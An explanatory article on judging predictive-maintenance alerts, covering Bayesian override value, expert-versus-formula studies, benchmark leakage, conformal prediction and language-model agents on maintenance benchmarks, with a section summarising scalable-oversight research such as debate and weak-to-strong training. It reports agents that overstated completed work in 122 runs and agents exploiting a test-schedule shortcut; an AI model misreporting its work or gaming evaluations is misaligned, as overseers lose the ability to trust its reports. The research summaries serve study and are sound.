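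The conundrum applies to failures in service, and engineers can partly get around it. Nowlan and Heap distinguish a functional failure, in which the equipment stops doing its job, from a potential failure, a detectable condition that shows a functional failure is approaching. A plant can collect hundreds of cracked bearings without letting one seize, and so learn whether its software finds cracks, but not how long a cracked bearing would have lasted. For parts whose failure would endanger an aircraft, the industry in the 1970s relied on manufacturers' tests. These produced so few results that engineers divided the tested life by a large factor, which Nowlan and Heap admit was arbitrary.

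Redundancy is another way to make outcomes observable. Nowlan and Heap note that designers can nearly always turn a safety risk into an economic one by adding a backup. A reliable standby pump reduces the loss from a single pump failure, which raises the action threshold. The operator can then leave some pumps with weaker alerts running and record what happens to them.

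## When an engineer's judgement adds to a better-informed model

An engineer usually has to rule on an alert long before the system has enough outcomes to prove its figures. Suppose the software has better data than the engineer, and its probabilities are more accurate than the engineer's own. A review can still improve the decision if it brings in something the software didn't have. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

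odds of failure after a finding = odds before × P(finding | failing) / P(finding | sound).

The odds are p / (1 − p), and the fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Suppose well-calibrated software gives a 30% chance that a pump's bearing is failing, and the engineer sends a technician to look. The inspection detects 80% of failing bearings and clears 90% of sound ones. Among 100 such pumps, it would clear 6 of the 30 with failing bearings and 63 of the 70 with sound ones. After a clean result, the chance that the bearing is failing drops to 6 in 69, or about 9%. If the technician reports a fault, the chance rises to 24 in 31, or 77%.

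If replacing the bearing costs $5,000 and a failure costs $100,000, the action threshold is a 5% chance of failure. The chance is still about 9% after a clean inspection, so the operator should replace the bearing anyway. An engineer could easily take the clean result as grounds for cancelling the job, which would cost the operator about $3,700 per pump on average.

If the engineer only rereads the vibration trace that the model used, the estimate should hardly change. The 30% is already the estimate for pumps with that trace, so the trace can't distinguish the failing pumps among them from the sound ones, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The ratio may differ a little from 1 if a trained engineer can see something in the trace that the model misses. The software's explanation of its own output is similarly weak evidence. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) found that explanations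 could add little information to what people's decisions already reflected, although the underlying data could have added a good deal.

The inspection's error rates must also hold for the pumps that the software flags. If the software has detected cracks beneath the surface, a visual inspection that finds 80% of bearing faults in general might find only 10% of those cracks. It would then clear 90% of the failing bearings and 90% of the sound ones, so a clean result would leave the probability of failure at 30%.

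### When overriding lowers the cost

An engineer should cancel a recommended repair only if the probability after the finding is below the action threshold p*. In terms of the evidence, this requires

P(finding | failing) / P(finding | sound) < [p* / (1 − p*)] / [p / (1 − p)],

where p is the software's probability. With p at 30% and p* at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.12, so the finding must be about eight times as likely on a sound bearing as on a failing one. The clean inspection is only 4.5 times as likely. A second clean result, from a different method with the same error rates, would bring the combined figure to about 20 and the probability down to 2%, which justifies cancelling. Repeating the first inspection would achieve much less, since it would probably miss the same fault again.

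Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, derive the general rule. They define boundary regret as the loss from keeping the model's preferred action after a person has supplied a finding that favours another. They prove that the value of consulting the person equals the expected boundary regret in any decision with a finite number of actions. If the software recommends a repair, the value of a review is

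Σ P(h) × max(0, C − pₕL), summing over all possible findings h,

where pₕ is the probability of failure after finding h, and C and L are again the cost of the repair and the loss it avoids. A finding that leaves pₕ above the action threshold adds nothing to the sum, however informative it is.

The inspection above is therefore worth nothing on the pump whose failure costs $100,000. On a pump whose failure costs $20,000, the threshold is 25%, so a clean result would cancel the repair, and the inspection is worth $2,250 before its own cost. It would also be worth about $1,030 on the first pump if the software had predicted a 2% chance of failure, because finding a fault would raise that to 14% and trigger a repair that the operator would otherwise have skipped. Operators should have reviewers check predictions that a realistic finding could move across the threshold in either direction. Many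 of these will be predictions below the threshold, which nobody normally reviews.

### Whether reviewers know anything the model doesn't

An operator can test whether its engineers contribute information the model lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) devised such a test in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* and applied it to 2,893 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates these patients' risk from nine inputs. They compared patients with the same score and found that, at most scores, physicians' decisions to admit or discharge still predicted who would come to harm. The physicians were evidently using something the score missed, perhaps what they saw when they examined the patient.

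The physicians might also have been combining the nine inputs better than the formula does. To rule that out, Alur and colleagues compared only patients with identical inputs. This split the sample into 669 groups, most with just a handful of patients. The results still suggested that physicians had extra information, but couldn't show which patients most needed a physician's opinion.

A plant could take all the alerts where the model's estimated chance of a fault was around 30% and compare those its engineers approved with those they rejected. If the same share of each group has a real fault, the engineers are adding nothing to the model's prediction. The plant would need to know the condition of every bearing at the time of the decision, so it would have to dismantle the parts it removed and inspect at least a sample of the pumps it left alone.

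Even engineers who pass this test may rarely improve a decision. Shah and colleagues paired an X-ray classifier with five radiologists, who each read 500 chest images for five conditions. Adding the radiologists' readings improved the logarithmic score by 0.387 on average, a large gain. When missed disease and needless treatment were treated as equally harmful, the readings that added the most information also tended to have the most decision value. When needless treatment was treated as five times as harmful, the probability of disease needed to justify treatment rose to 83%, and in 18 of the 25 pairings of radiologist and condition, no reading would have changed any decision. In the 10% of images where radiologist and model disagreed most, 97% of the disagreements had no decision value.

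Maintenance more often resembles the opposite case, in which a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm and the threshold is 17%. In that case, 28% of the sharpest disagreements had no decision value. These figures are less certain than the theorem behind them, because they are estimates from a fitted model and the "true" diagnosis was the majority vote of the other four radiologists.

### Experts against formulas

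Psychologists have compared expert judgement with statistical rules since at least 1954, when Paul Meehl published a book on the subject. Given the same facts about a patient or a prisoner, a simple rule usually predicted the outcome at least as well as a clinician. Meehl later remarked, as quoted by Alur and colleagues, that the many and varied studies were "coming out so uniformly in the same direction". A 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues also found that statistical methods generally matched or beat clinicians, though often by a modest margin.

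Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed that even crude formulas that add up a few relevant factors with equal weights often do better than experts. Unlike people, a formula treats the same facts the same way every time. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which facts matter but poor at combining them.

An engineer is justified in ignoring a fleet average only if they know something that sets their pump apart. Engineers sometimes object that an average can't describe their particular pump, as the psychologist Gordon Allport objected about individual patients, but that alone isn't a reason to ignore it. Meehl allowed for such knowledge in his example of a formula which predicts that a man will very probably go to the cinema tonight, when an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula, because the broken leg is decisive and too rare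 for the formula to have included.

Maintenance has its own broken-leg cases, in which an engineer has decisive information that the model lacks. If a technician replaced the bearing yesterday and the software is still analysing last week's vibration, its 30% failure estimate applies to a part that is no longer in the machine. The new bearing still carries some risk, including the risk that the technician installed it badly. A sensor fault is nearly as decisive. If a loose accelerometer caused the alert, the evidence for the 30% estimate disappears and the probability of failure returns to the base rate, not to zero. The engineer should still check whether a failing bearing shook the sensor loose.

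Other facts are less conclusive. If the pump will run at half load from next week, the risk is probably lower than the software's figure, but the engineer has to estimate by how much. A new bearing supplier is a reason to distrust the 30%, because the software learned from the old supplier's bearings. But the new bearings may last longer or fail sooner, so the engineer has no reason to think the figure is too high and would be wrong to cancel the repair because of the change.

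People also see too many exceptions to a model's predictions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that when clinicians were free to depart from a statistical rule, they made more wrong corrections than right ones. An operator can guard against this by asking the engineer to name the fact behind each override and then recording what happened to the machine.

Recorded facts can also go into the software, which leaves the engineer less to add. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, describes an agency that instead gave its algorithm only a family's history and left the current concerns to its workers. The paper suggests this may help explain why the workers and the algorithm did well together. Withholding data is harder to defend in maintenance, because software that has the repair log will always include yesterday's bearing replacement, whereas a busy engineer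 might overlook it. Engineers are more useful for facts that no database has a field for, such as an unfamiliar smell near the motor.

### Knowledge built into the model

If Dawes was right about what experts do well, engineers may contribute more by helping to build a model than by overruling it. Saley, Moyaux and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry*, tried this on a machine that takes samples of nuclear material. They had data from 55 operating cycles in 2021 and 2022, with pressures, temperatures and angles recorded every minute. They trained the same three types of model twice, once on the data alone and once with rules from the plant's documents and experts. According to one rule, the needle valve has a fault if the internal pressure hasn't dropped below 50 hPa in the first five minutes of sampling.

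The rules changed the data before any model processed it. The data-only version deleted records with missing values, whereas the version with rules distinguished maintenance shutdowns from lost signals and used earlier cycles to fill in the values lost with the signal. It also checked whether unusual readings were errors or real warnings. The best data-only result was an F1 score of 56% at three hours' notice. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the share of faults detected.) At 24 hours, the same type of model scored 12% without the rules and 93% with them.

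The improvement is probably real, but the two scores don't measure the same task. Saley and colleagues also used the rules to redefine the faults to be predicted, which raised the number of fault records from 73 of 4,666 to 1,490 of 5,994. A high F1 is easier to reach when faults are more common. A model that always predicted a fault would score about 3% on the first dataset and 40% on the second. The second dataset also includes each fault's severity, consequence and priority, which define the new target. If the models received these variables as inputs, part of the 93% may come from information that already defined the answer. A fair comparison would test both versions on the same faults, without those variables, on cycles not used to develop either version. Saley and colleagues had not yet run the system online.

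### Rejecting a pattern because nobody can explain it

An engineer who has no new evidence about the pump may still doubt the pattern behind an alert, such as the motor-bearing temperatures that one Salem classifier associated with a diffuser fault. Engineers usually check whether a pattern is plausible by asking if any known mechanism would produce it. This check rejects spurious patterns, but it also rejects real ones whose mechanism isn't yet known.

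Suppose software has found 60 patterns that seem to precede failures, of which 10 are real and 50 are coincidences. Engineers can suggest a mechanism for 7 of the real patterns, but also for 15 of the coincidences, because plausible explanations are easy to invent. If the operator accepts only patterns with a suggested mechanism, it keeps 22, of which about a third are real. It discards 35 coincidences and 3 real patterns.

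Engineers have the most reason to demand a mechanism when a plant has many sensors and few failures. Software that searches thousands of combinations of readings will almost certainly find one that preceded all four failures, and it may take years for enough new failures to show that the pattern was a coincidence. Knowing the mechanism also helps engineers predict when a pattern will stop holding. If vibration at 76 Hz comes from balls rolling over a pit, an engineer can calculate the new frequency when the shaft speed changes. If the pattern is an unexplained temperature range, the engineer can't tell whether it will still hold in summer.

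However, people have often found useful regularities before they could explain them. In the mid-nineteenth century, August Wöhler tested railway axles under repeated loads and found how the stress affected the number of loads they survived. Engineers used curves of this relationship in their designs for decades before microscope work in 1903 showed how slip within the metal's grains starts a crack. Familiar mechanisms can also mislead, as the apparent sign of fouling at Salem did.

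A missing mechanism should therefore lower the probability, and the engineer can estimate by how much. In the example, an unexplained pattern has a 3 in 38 chance of being real. Suppose the software gives a pump a 30% chance of failure because of one such pattern, and the fleet's base rate is 0.2%. If the software's figure is right when the pattern is real, and the base rate applies when it is a coincidence, the pump's overall chance of failure is about 2.6%. That is below the 5% threshold for a replacement, but well above the 0.5% threshold for a reliable inspection. If engineers could suggest a mechanism, the figure would be about 10%, high enough to justify replacing the bearing. So the lack of a plausible mechanism can justify an inspection instead of a replacement, but it seldom justifies doing nothing. As outcomes accumulate, if the pattern keeps predicting new failures, the lack of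 a mechanism becomes a weaker reason to doubt it.

### Supervising a model stronger than its supervisor

AI safety researchers study how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, a harder version of the engineer's problem that they call scalable oversight. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised individual judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Accuracy was about 50% when judges questioned a single AI adviser who argued for one side, an arrangement known as consultancy. Weaker AI judges mostly did not improve by a comparable amount from debate, and some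 did worse.

An engineer reading the software's explanation for an alert is much like the judge in a consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes experiments in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result. Those advisers had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which maintenance software doesn't do, so the harm in a plant is probably smaller. But a fluent explanation may still be just as persuasive when the alert is false.

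*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used a fairer comparison, in which every system argued for its own conclusion. On programming and logic problems, adding a critic helped AI judges in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The share of wrong answers that these judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish these conditions as a general rule, but the pattern fits the Bayesian account. A critique based on the same sensor data isn't independent evidence about a pump, but it can direct the engineer to a check that would provide some, for example by pointing out that a technician remounted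 the accelerometer the day before the alert.

How well such a check protects the engineer depends on its error rates. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) bases its guarantees on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. A plant that doesn't know these rates for its inspections can't tell how much a clean result should change the 30%.

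In another line of research, weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) recounts the original 2023 experiments, in which a GPT-4-level model learned only from a GPT-2-level model's labels and closed a substantial part of the performance gap between them. By analogy, maintenance software that learns from engineers' diagnoses could become better than the engineers. But the gain can disappear when the weaker model labels unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) had a weak model trained on clean photographs label images corrupted in 19 different ways. For 11 of these, the strong model ended up worse than its teacher. Engineers who label readings from a new type of pump, or from an old type on unfamiliar duty,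 may pass on their mistakes to the software in the same way.

Researchers study weak supervision because the true answer may never become available. In maintenance, the answer often emerges when a machine fails or a technician dismantles it. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that earlier weak-to-strong methods didn't match training on correct labels, so an operator that can afford teardowns should prefer their results to engineers' opinions as training data. Teardowns are also useful for a test called sandwiching, which *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes as having a non-expert supervise a capable model with some technique, then comparing the result with what expert supervision achieves. A plant could have junior engineers review alerts with a new tool, then score their decisions against what technicians find inside the machines.

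Checking maintenance predictions is more like AI oversight when failures are rare and critical, because engineers may not learn for decades whether a prediction was right, and when a decision is due before the outcome is known. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments with four oversight games in which every method succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Engineering reviews that rely on argument alone will probably weaken in the same way. Inspections don't lose their value like this, because a technician can use a gauge without understanding the software.

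Specialists can also help to measure a system that covers more faults than any one of them understands. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows that labels stating only what a case is *not* can give an unbiased estimate of accuracy. Suppose every faulty pump has one of five faults, each with its own specialist. For each pump, the operator picks a specialist at random and asks whether the fault is theirs. Among the pumps where the answer is no, let q be the share in which the specialist has ruled out the software's own diagnosis. If the specialists are right,

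accuracy = 1 − 4q,

so a q of 5% means that the software is right 80% of the time. The multiplication by four also magnifies chance variation, so the estimate needs more cases than one based on full diagnoses.

### Scoring the experts

Some failures are too rare to give any statistics, so operators often have to ask experts for probabilities. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights the experts by measured performance instead of seniority. The analyst first asks them seed questions, to which the analyst already knows the answers but the experts don't. At a plant, the analyst might ask how many days a certain bearing ran after its vibration first passed the limit. Each expert gives a median estimate, a low value that they think the true number has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

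Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert's true answers should fall into the four resulting ranges 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these shares pᵢ and the observed shares sᵢ. For N questions, the analyst computes

D = 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The calibration score is the approximate chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large, taken from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose engineers answer ten questions each, with their errors split evenly between too high and too low. An engineer whose outer limits miss the truth twice scores about 0.83, one who misses four times scores 0.10, and one who misses six times scores 0.002. The analyst weights each expert by this score multiplied by a measure of how narrow their ranges are, excludes experts below a chosen calibration cutoff, and averages the rest. Calibration affects the weight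 much more than narrowness does, so an engineer can't gain much weight by giving narrow ranges that often miss the truth.

The analyst can test the software on the same questions, provided it gives ranges and its training data didn't include the answers. An operator could then weight the software and its reviewers by the same standard, but both may rely on the same data and therefore make the same errors.

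The relevance of the scores depends on how closely the seed questions match the failure being judged. An engineer who judges ordinary bearing wear well may be poor at judging a rare rotor crack, and there may be no rotor cracks with known outcomes to use as seed questions. The best substitutes are probably cases of the same failure mechanism on less critical machines, where the operator could let the damage develop and measure it.

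## What tests on past data and benchmarks show

Few plants have enough machines with known failure dates to test a prediction system, so researchers share datasets. They typically test predictions of remaining useful life on run-to-failure datasets, which contain sensor readings from each machine from good health until failure. Operators seldom have such records because they repair machines before failure, so most of the shared data come from simulators and test rigs.

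The best-known example is C-MAPSS, a dataset NASA published in 2008 and named after the simulator that produced it. Each simulated jet engine starts with a little random wear and then develops a fault, which grows until the engine's health reaches a set limit. The dataset gives 21 sensor readings for every flight, or cycle. Developers train a model on engines with complete histories, then test how well it predicts the number of cycles left for engines whose records stop before failure. N-CMAPSS, its 2021 successor, uses the same simulator with conditions from real flights and gives readings throughout each flight.

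Simulated engines are easier to predict than real ones. Their damage follows equations that the simulator's developers chose, so a model can score well by learning those equations, and the simulation leaves out repairs partway through an engine's life. Test rigs wear out real bearings, but under loads high enough to destroy them in hours or weeks, and each dataset covers few bearings. *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler* (Chen, Zeng and Barros, 2026) lists three such datasets, with 15, 17 and 4 bearings. None has enough bearings to produce the 29 straight detections needed to show that a system finds 90% of failures.

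### How researchers score remaining life

The usual measures are the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the error, and the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight. Both count a prediction that is 20 cycles too long the same as one that is 20 cycles too short. But a prediction that is too short leads the operator to waste some of the engine's useful life, while one that is too long may let the engine fail in service.

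A 2008 data challenge based on the NASA simulator therefore used an uneven score, which many researchers have adopted since. Let d be the predicted remaining life minus the true one. The penalty is

e^(−d/13) − 1 if the prediction is early (d < 0), and

e^(d/10) − 1 if it is late (d ≥ 0).

The score gives a penalty of 3.7 to a prediction 20 cycles early and 6.4 to one 20 cycles late. At 50 cycles the penalties are 46 and 147, so one very late prediction can outweigh dozens of good ones. The constants 13 and 10, which set how fast the early and late penalties grow, don't come from any plant's costs, so an operator who compares vendors on this score is accepting someone else's view of how much worse a late prediction is than an early one.

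A model trained to minimise this score will also predict a shorter life than its best estimate, because the score penalises overestimates more than underestimates. If a planner takes that figure for a best estimate and subtracts a safety margin, the planner allows for the same risk twice. An engineer should ask the vendor whether the software gives a best estimate or a figure already shortened for caution.

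The 2025 challenge of the PHM Society, which is named for prognostics and health management, the field that covers predicting machine failures, also penalised late predictions more than early ones. *Winning a Predictive Maintenance Data Challenge with Engineering Expertise* (Pankaj, 2025) describes the task. Teams received data from only four jet engines and had to predict how many flights remained before each of three events: a workshop visit for the high-pressure turbine, a workshop visit for the high-pressure compressor, and a compressor wash. The test engines flew under conditions absent from the training data, some of their sensors were missing, and the organisers had shuffled the order of their flights.

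The winning team, from the software company MathWorks, estimated the missing readings from the others and built an indicator of compressor health. The indicator recovered after each wash, as an engineer would expect, and the team used this to model the events. This is a good example of engineering knowledge improving a model, but Pankaj reports no scores, and MathWorks sells the software the team used. With four training engines, luck may have affected the ranking. An airline also has some choice about when to send an engine to the workshop, so a model could do well by learning the airline's habits.

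### High scores that don't carry over to the next machine

Published accuracy figures often depend on how the researchers set up the test. Chen and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, read 20 papers and rebuild their methods. They then compared the methods' results under each paper's own testing rules with results under stricter ones.

On C-MAPSS, papers usually cap the remaining life at 125 cycles, so an engine with 300 cycles left counts as having 125. The reason is that a healthy engine's readings hardly show whether it has 150 cycles left or 300. But the cap also removes the largest errors from the score. With the cap, three of four rebuilt methods came close to their published errors, at 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. Without it, the same four methods were wrong by 31 to 37 cycles on the same engines. Engines far from failure explain only part of the difference, because the uncapped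 versions were still wrong by 25 to 34 cycles on engines within 125 cycles of failure.

Leakage, where information about the test cases gets into the training data, can inflate results even more. For a widely used dataset from Case Western Reserve University, researchers deliberately damaged a handful of bearings and recorded their vibration. Models passed 99% accuracy on this dataset long ago. But developers cut each recording into short segments, and if segments of one recording end up in both the training and test sets, a model can recognise the recording, for example by its background noise, without learning anything about the fault.

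The remedy is to test on machines whose data was kept entirely out of training. Chen and colleagues did this with three methods on another bearing dataset, from Paderborn. The methods were 58–67% accurate, compared with the published 99.7–99.9%. All three mistook an inner-ring fault for an outer-ring fault, an error that an engineer could catch by checking the frequency of the knocks. Chen and colleagues followed the papers' descriptions of the test but couldn't obtain the original division of the data, so part of the gap may come from a difference in the test.

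Testing on machines kept out of the training data isn't always fair either. In a dataset on air-handling units, experimenters introduced faults in every unit on the same schedule, so the date and time alone predicted the fault. Most of the leading AI agents that Chen and colleagues tested found and used this pattern. The agents' models did well on units they had never seen because those units shared the schedule. When Chen and colleagues shifted each unit's clock by a random amount, scores of up to 86 out of 100 fell to about 18 or less. The link one Salem classifier made between bearing temperatures and a diffuser fault could be a similar pattern. An engineer who reads a vendor's accuracy figure should ask whether any machine appears in both the training and test data, and whether the test machines share a site, season or test schedule with the others.

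### Turning past errors into a range

Even with an accurate average error, an engineer can't tell how far off the next forecast might be. Split conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to build a prediction interval. The developer trains the model on data from some machines and keeps data from others for calibration. For example, a plant might set aside nine bearings whose failure dates it knows.

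1. The developer runs the model on the nine bearings and compares its predictions with what happened. Suppose four predictions were too long, by 3, 6, 11 and 19 days, and five were too short, by 2, 5, 8, 14 and 32 days.
2. Ignoring direction, the developer sorts the errors: 2, 3, 5, 6, 8, 11, 14, 19, 32.
3. For 80% coverage with n bearings, the developer takes the error in position 0.8 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is position 8, or 19 days.
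4. The software adds and subtracts 19 days from each new prediction. A forecast of 40 days becomes a range of 21 to 59 days.

The method works because of a simple fact about ranks. If the new bearing comes from the same population as the other nine, its error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten are sorted. The chance that it is no larger than the eighth of the nine known errors is therefore 8 in 10. In general,

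P(true life lies in the range) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is the accepted share of misses. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability: the order in which the machines appear must carry no information. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the model works or how bearings wear, which makes it attractive for software that an engineer can't inspect. A bad model simply gets wide ranges.

Few failures also mean wide ranges. For 90% coverage, the developer has to use the largest of the nine errors, which makes the range 8 to 72 days, too wide for most planning. For 95%, the formula requires a tenth error, and there are only nine, so the only valid range is unlimited. The plant would need at least 19 calibration failures for 95% and 99 for 99%. Equipment with critical failures will rarely have that many.

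An engineer who wants to know how long a pump can wait for maintenance needs only the lower limit. Among bearings that failed earlier than forecast, the largest error was 19 days. The method therefore gives at least a 90% chance that a bearing will last no less than its forecast minus 19 days, which is 21 days for a forecast of 40.

These percentages are averages over many machines and many possible calibration sets. With only nine calibration bearings, there is about a one in eight chance that the 80% ranges will cover fewer than 65% of future bearings. The average can also hide poor results for machines close to failure, where they matter most. If 90% of a fleet is far from failure, and the ranges cover 95% of those machines but only 45% of the rest, overall coverage is still 90%.

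Drift breaks the guarantee because the new machines no longer resemble the old ones. Suppose the plant raises the load on its pumps, so that every bearing fails 15 days sooner, and the model doesn't allow for the change. The 19-day margin would then have covered six of the nine bearings instead of eight, and the other three would have failed before the range began. Nothing in the software's output would show this until the bearings failed.

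Censoring causes a different problem, because the method needs real failure dates. If the operator repairs every bearing that triggers an alert, only bearings that failed without an alert have failure dates, and the model's errors on them may not be typical. The developer can still get a valid lower limit by treating repair dates as failure dates, since a repaired bearing would have lasted at least until its repair. But that limit may be far too cautious, and this approach gives no valid upper limit.

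### A trust score for turbines without measurements

Another approach is to have the software rate each of its own predictions. Potts, Hackney and colleagues (2026) did this for a fleet of 57 gas turbines in *Trust-Aware Predictive Emissions Monitoring for Gas Turbine Fleets with Limited Labelled Data*. Their model predicts nitrogen oxide emissions, not failures, but they faced a familiar shortage of training data because only one of the turbines had emissions measurements.

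Researchers trained several copies of a neural network from different random starting points and collected four signals for each prediction: the uncertainty the networks output, the disagreement among them, a confidence value they had learned from their own errors, and the distance between the current readings and the training data. They then trained a second model on the measured turbine to predict the actual error from these signals. This model converts its predicted error into a trust score from 0 to 100.

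On the measured turbine, the score separated good predictions from bad ones, with an average error of 0.22 for high-trust predictions, 0.77 for medium trust and 1.11 for low trust. Selecting predictions by the learned confidence value alone also lowered the average error, from 0.20 for all predictions to 0.07 for the most confident 10%. But 6,401 of the 6,473 scored predictions were high-trust and only four were low-trust, so there is very little evidence about bad predictions.

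On the other 56 turbines, only 45% of predictions were high-trust, and the prediction intervals were about eight times as wide, even for readings the system classed as familiar. The signals evidently respond to unfamiliar turbines. Nobody measured those turbines' emissions, so it is unknown whether a score of 80 means the same for them as for the measured turbine.

One result suggests that a high trust score doesn't mean the same accuracy on other turbines. The networks also predicted the next sensor readings, which every turbine records. Among high-trust predictions, the average error on these readings was 0.15 for the measured turbine and 0.66 for the others. Potts and colleagues describe the score as an estimate of reliability, not a measurement of accuracy, and want to validate it on more turbines. Temporary measurements on even a few others would help, because the developers could set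 the score on some turbines and test it on the rest. Operators should ask for similar tests at other sites when failure-prediction software bases its confidence figures on a single site.

### Alerts for 3,275 of 5,045 trucks

A test on Scania trucks shows that judging alerts one at a time can be misleading. Scania released data on an engine component it calls only Component X for a competition in 2024. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, trained a model on 23,550 trucks and tested it on 5,045 others. The model puts each truck in one of five classes, from 0 (healthy) to 4 (about to fail). Any class above 0 counts as an alert.

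| True class | Trucks | Alert | No alert | Penalty per truck without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 4,903 | 3,147 | 1,756 | 0 |
| 1 | 26 | 24 | 2 | 200 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 41 | 39 | 2 | 400 |
| 4 (most urgent) | 60 | 52 | 8 | 500 |

The model flagged 128 of the 142 trucks in a warning class, or 90%. It also flagged 3,147 healthy trucks, so only 3.9% of its alerts were right, with about 25 false alerts for each correct one. After a few weeks of investigating these alerts, most engineers would conclude that the software is useless and start rejecting them.

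Under the competition's rules, rejecting every alert would be a mistake. A false alert adds 7 to 10 penalty points, depending on the class the model chose, while a missed truck adds 200 to 500. Understating the urgency of a real problem adds more points than overstating it. The model's total was 37,733 points: 30,951 for false alerts, 5,800 for the 14 missed trucks and 982 for putting trucks in the wrong warning class. If an engineer rejected every alert, the total would rise by about 49%, to 56,100.

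Each correct alert saved about 385 points on average and each false one cost just under 10, so acting on alerts lowered the total cost if more than about 2.5% of them were right. These alerts were right 3.9% of the time. Only 0.8% of the trucks without an alert were in a warning class, so leaving them alone was also correct. In the whole test fleet, 2.8% of trucks were in a warning class, slightly above the 2.5% threshold. Putting every truck in class 4, without any model, would therefore cost less than doing nothing, at 49,671 points. Dimidov and colleagues list an earlier competition entry with exactly that cost, which suggests that its model put every truck in class 4.

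The engineer's verdict depends on the penalties. If the penalty for a false alert were 1.6 times as high, about 16 points instead of 10, the model's classifications would incur a higher total penalty than ignoring it, and the engineer who rejected every alert would be right. A developer could then retune the model to give fewer alerts. The rules also assume that every workshop visit costs the same, however many there are, but a real fleet that called in 65% of its trucks would not have enough mechanics. Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alerts turn predictive maintenance into a kind of preventive maintenance. Before judging the alerts, an operator has to replace the competition's penalties with its own costs.

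An engineer with a quick check could do better than either following the model or rejecting every alert. Suppose the check, like the inspection considered earlier, detects 80% of real problems and clears 90% of healthy trucks. Applied to all 3,275 alerts, it would remove about 2,830 false ones, saving about 27,900 points, and wrongly clear about 26 trucks, losing about 9,900. The net gain would be about 18,000 points, so the check would be worthwhile if it cost less than about 5.5 points per truck. A clean result would change the decision, because it lowers a truck's probability of a real problem from 3.9% to about 0.9%, which is below the threshold.

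The model's finer distinctions are much less useful. Of the 82 trucks in classes 1 to 3, it put one in the right class and 73 in class 4, so a planner can't use the class to decide which truck to call in first. The model's most influential input was the time of the truck's last reading. Low and medium values pushed predictions towards imminent failure, although a component that wears out should become more likely to fail over time. The pattern might reflect how the records were collected more than the state of the component. However, Chen and colleagues found no shortcut in the version of the Scania data they used.

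### Language models on maintenance tasks

Testing a language model means grading whole answers, which is harder than comparing a class or a number with the truth. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote the 141 tasks in *AssetOpsBench* with reliability engineers over 18 months. The tasks use data from four chillers and two air-handling units in a data centre, including 2.3 million sensor readings and 11 years of work orders. An agent (a language model that can call software tools) has to find the relevant data, analyse them and answer in words.

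In one task, the agent must forecast a chiller's energy use. The chiller was switched off during the recorded period, so the right answer is that the data don't support a forecast. Another language model grades each answer against a written description of a good one, scoring whether the agent completed the task, retrieved the right data and verified its result. To choose this grader, Patel and colleagues compared candidate models with four human experts on 40 tasks. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts only 69% of the time, so the researchers chose Llama 4 Maverick, which agreed more often but was also one of the models being tested.

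GPT-4.1 came first, completing 65% of the tasks when it could decide each step as it went. It completed 38% when it had to plan every step in advance. An automated analysis of 881 runs found 160 cases in which an agent failed to recover from an error and 122 in which it overstated what it had completed. An engineer therefore shouldn't treat an agent's statement that it has checked something as evidence that it did. Some failures were easy to reduce. For example, letting the specialised agents ask for clarification raised Llama 4 Maverick's completion rate from 59% to 66%.

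*Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations*, a follow-up by the makers of a graph database, shows how much the results depend on the scoring method. It describes moving the data into a network of linked equipment, sensors and failure modes, so that the language model only had to write database queries. The paper reports that GPT-4's success rate rose from 65% to 82%, but the higher figure comes from a different scoring method. Under the original criteria, with another model as judge, GPT-4 scored 67% and GPT-4.1 scored 71%, so the real gain may be closer to 5 points than to 17. The paper also reports 99% for a version without a language model, which used routines the developers had written for the known types of question. In 53 of 139 cases, those routines answered without consulting the graph.

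Newer models do better on similar work. *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 99 tasks, such as predicting remaining life and checking compliance with safety standards. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 80.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 64.6%. In most failures, agents called the right tools in the wrong order. Opus 4.6 solved only 25% without the specialised tools, so its success depended largely on the established algorithms it called. Success also fell from 84% on familiar kinds of equipment to 43% when agents had to transfer from bearings to motors.

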